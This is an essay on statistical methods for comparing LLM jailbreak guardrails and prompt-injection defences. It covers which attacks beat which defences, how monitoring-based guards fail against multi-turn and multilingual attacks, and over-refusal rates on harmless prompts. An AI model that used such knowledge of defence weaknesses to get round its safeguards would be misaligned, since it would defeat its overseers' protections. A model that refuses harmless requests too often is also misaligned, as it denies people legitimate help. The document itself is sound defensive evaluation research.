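When researchers test defences on several datasets, they should report each result before any average. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 guardrails (filters and similar checks around a model) against nine attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The prompt-checking version of WildGuard and GradientCuff had almost the same average attack success rate (ASR) but very different weaknesses.

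| Attack | Prompts | WildGuard | GradientCuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Fuzzer | 100 | 0% | 36% |
| TAP | 100 | 3% | 7% |
| ActorAttack (several turns) | 600 | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| X-Teaming (several turns) | 100 | 96% | 64% |
| Average of all nine attacks | | 14.3% | 14.8% |

The differences between the defences on LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming are far too large to be chance, and they go in opposite directions. The average hides this, which is the most useful information here. Without X-Teaming, WildGuard would average 4.1% and GradientCuff 8.6%, so WildGuard would look twice as good. Weighting each attack by its number of prompts would put GradientCuff slightly ahead, at 8.3% against WildGuard's 8.6%. The average is a reasonable summary when one defence leads on every dataset, or when the weights match the attacks that users expect to face.

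A hierarchical model treats the dataset as a source of variation instead of averaging it away. If $p_{dk}$ is the true ASR of defence $d$ on dataset $k$, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_{dk}}{1-p_{dk}}=\mu+\beta_d+u_k+v_{dk},\qquad u_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\quad v_{dk}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\tau^2)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall level, $\beta_d$ is the effect of the defence, $u_k$ is the difficulty of the dataset, and $v_{dk}$ is how much better or worse the defence does on that dataset than the other terms predict. If $\tau$ is small, one ranking of the defences works for all the datasets. If $\tau$ is larger than the differences between the $\beta_d$, the ranking depends on the dataset. The model also pulls extreme scores from small samples towards the average, which partly corrects the exaggeration caused by picking the best score.

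Ignoring $\tau$ can make a result look much more certain than it is. Suppose defence B beats defence A by 10 and 4 points on two datasets and loses by 2 points on a third, and each difference has a standard error of 3 points. The average advantage is 4 points. If we count only chance error within each dataset, the standard error of that average is 1.7 points and the p-value is about 0.02. If we also treat the datasets as a sample from a wider range, the standard error is 3.5 points and the p-value is about 0.37. Three datasets are too few to estimate $\tau$ well, so it is better to report the three differences separately.

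Geng and colleagues publish results for 13 datasets, which is enough for a rough version of this analysis. PISanitizer and DataFilter are both meant to keep a model on the user's task when a document contains an injection. Against the adapted attack, DataFilter's ASR was on average 28 points lower than PISanitizer's. Treating each dataset as one observation gives a standard error of 9 points and a 95% interval of about 8 to 49 points. The interval is probably too narrow, because three of the datasets are parts of one collection and two others share a source.

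| Datasets | PISanitizer ASR | DataFilter ASR | PISanitizer utility | DataFilter utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts (4) | 90% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| Retrieved passages (3) | 93% | 77% | 93% | 88% |
| Long documents and code (6) | 80% | 23% | 48% | 26% |
| All 13 | 86% | 58% | 74% | 63% |

DataFilter's advantage comes mainly from long documents, where it also cut the model's utility (its score on the user's task with no attack) by almost half. It may stop injections there partly by damaging text the model needs. On short texts, PISanitizer had a slightly lower attack success rate (ASR) on all four datasets, although both defences failed almost completely.

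### Many defences in one test

Security Cube, a framework by Xu and colleagues, tests five defences against the same 13 attacks on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. It measures the relative reduction in attack success rate (ASR), so a fall from 40% to 10% counts as a 75% reduction. The next table shows the published reductions averaged over the attacks.

| Defence | Method | Mistral | Llama | Extra delay |
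|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | Checks the model's internal activity | 88% | 92% | 3.2 s |
| CircuitBreaker | Retrains the model | 71% | 77% | 0.2 s |
| LlamaGuard | Classifies the text | 69% | 58% | 0.8 s |
| Aligner | Rewrites the response | 45% | 39% | 29.7 s |
| SelfReminder | Adds a safety reminder to the system prompt | 31% | 91% | 1.4 s |

The first four defences rank in the same order on both models, but SelfReminder comes last on Mistral and a close second on Llama. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reminder has less to reinforce on Mistral because Mistral's safety training is weaker. If a researcher tested only one model, their advice about SelfReminder, the easiest defence to install, would depend heavily on which model they chose.

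Hidden State Guard ranked first, but it stopped fewer than half of the otherwise successful attacks from ActorBreaker, which works over several turns, and from Multijail, which uses languages other than English. Xu and colleagues note that defences of this type still need tests against attackers who take into account that internal activity is monitored. Averaging relative reductions also gives every attack equal weight, although one succeeded on 97% of requests against undefended Llama and another on only 11%.

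Security Cube measures usefulness with mathematics, logic and question-answering tasks, on which SelfReminder caused little or no loss. Such tasks rarely resemble harmful requests, so they may not show that a defence refuses too many harmless ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested SelfReminder and RPO, another defence that adds text to the prompt, on language models that generate text by diffusion. With either defence, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks. On XSTest's harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts, the refusal rate was 12.2% with no defence, about 20.6% with SelfReminder and 28.3% with RPO. The paper proposes a rival defence and studies an unusual kind of model, so increases of this size may not occur elsewhere. The difference between the two sets of results is still a good reason to test defences on both kinds of harmless prompt.

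Wang and colleagues measured wrongful refusals for all their guardrails. The prompt-checking version of GuardReasoner had the lowest average ASR, at 13.5%, compared with 23.7% for the undefended model. By their normalised scores, it also wrongly flagged at least 9.7% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a large set of harmless requests that sound harmful. A version of SelfDefend had the highest rate, at 22.1%. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since Beyer and colleagues criticise OR-Bench for including ambiguous prompts, such as a request for an email that resembles phishing.

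Wang and colleagues also combined delay, memory use, wrongful refusals, ASR and the share of attacks that the guardrail itself let through into one equally weighted score. GuardReasoner's prompt-checking version came last of the 13 on this score because it is slow and needs a lot of memory. A company with strict limits on delay might agree with that ranking, but one that protects a dangerous capability probably would not. Publishing the separate measures lets each reader choose the weights.

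The original papers on such defences rarely give a useful ranking to compare with these results, because so many report an ASR near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have near-zero ASRs. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable, because they used different benchmarks for different defences.

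*PIArena* shows more clearly how the ranking of defences can change. The next table gives ASRs for eight defences on a small Qwen3 model. It covers two older benchmarks, OPI and SEP, and the platform's own datasets, which were tested with both a fixed attack and the adapted one.

| Defence | OPI | SEP | Fixed attack | Adapted attack | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 72% | 72% | 99% | 74% |
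| Attention Tracker | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 15% |
| SecAlign++ | 1% | 1% | 7% | 21% | 58% |
| DataSentinel | 0% | 29% | 12% | 45% | 55% |
| DataFilter | 7% | 1% | 22% | 58% | 63% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 0% | 22% | 79% | 72% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 3% | 4% | 86% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 25% | 92% | 66% |
| PromptArmor | 31% | 69% | 58% | 92% | 74% |

Attention Tracker, PIGuard and PromptGuard all have an ASR of 0% on both older benchmarks, but their ASRs under the adapted attack are 1%, 79% and 92%. PISanitizer falls from second place under the fixed attack to sixth under the adapted one. Geng also led the work on PISanitizer, so this team had no obvious motive to exaggerate its weakness.

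Utility also changes how the defences compare. Attention Tracker almost always stops the attack because it flags nearly everything, including most harmless documents, and on several datasets it left the model with no useful answers. No defence in the table combines an ASR below 50% under the adapted attack with utility close to the undefended 74%. SecAlign++ comes nearest, but it lowers utility by 16 points.

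### When a small test is enough

Beyer and colleagues favour larger tests but accept that small ones can reveal large effects. With 50 separate requests per defence, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the ASR from 90% to about 68%, or from 50% to about 24%. A paired test can detect smaller differences, since six differing results that all favour one defence are enough for significance at the 5% level, whatever the size of the set. A small test can therefore show that a new defence is better than none, but it can rarely separate two good defences, which may differ on only two or three of 50 requests.

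The compute that attacks require is a good reason to use small tests during development, but a weaker reason to use them for a paper's main claim. It does not justify a small test of wrongful refusals. As Beyer and colleagues point out, such a test needs only one response per prompt, and the CoCoNot dataset already has 1,306 suitable prompts.

A single working attack can disprove a claim that a defence is unbreakable. Nasr and colleagues take this approach, assuming an attacker with ample computing power and testing whether a defence can fail, not how much effort it takes to break. But one successful attack doesn't show which of two imperfect defences is better, and a defence that makes attacks take a hundred times more effort may still be worth having.

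Polo and colleagues showed in *tinyBenchmarks* that well-chosen subsets can also predict full scores, with an average error of nearly 2 points. That is accurate enough to estimate roughly how a familiar kind of system would score on the same benchmark, but not to rank defences that differ by only 2 or 3 points.

Beyer and colleagues add that machine learning often advances despite flawed tests. They cite image generators, which improved rapidly while researchers criticised the standard measures of image quality. This is somewhat reassuring for the field as a whole, where many noisy results can add up, but it does not help someone choose between two defences now.

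### What a paper should report

Beyer and colleagues want conferences to make reporting rules mandatory and to write them for each subfield, because researchers tend to ignore general advice. For a comparison of defences, a paper should report:

- the test items or their identifiers, how many there were, and how the researchers selected them
- the exact model version, system prompt, conversation template, numerical precision and sampling settings
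- the attack budget, whether the score allows one attempt or many, and how the researchers adapted the attacks to each defence
- the judge, with its error rates on a hand-checked sample from each defence
- the outcome of every run on every item, with code numbers in place of sensitive text
- the difference between the defences, with a confidence interval and a paired test
- every defence and version the researchers tried, any correction for multiple comparisons, and the winner's score on fresh items
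- separate results for each dataset and each type of attack
- the share of harmless requests refused with and without each defence, along with the added delay and cost
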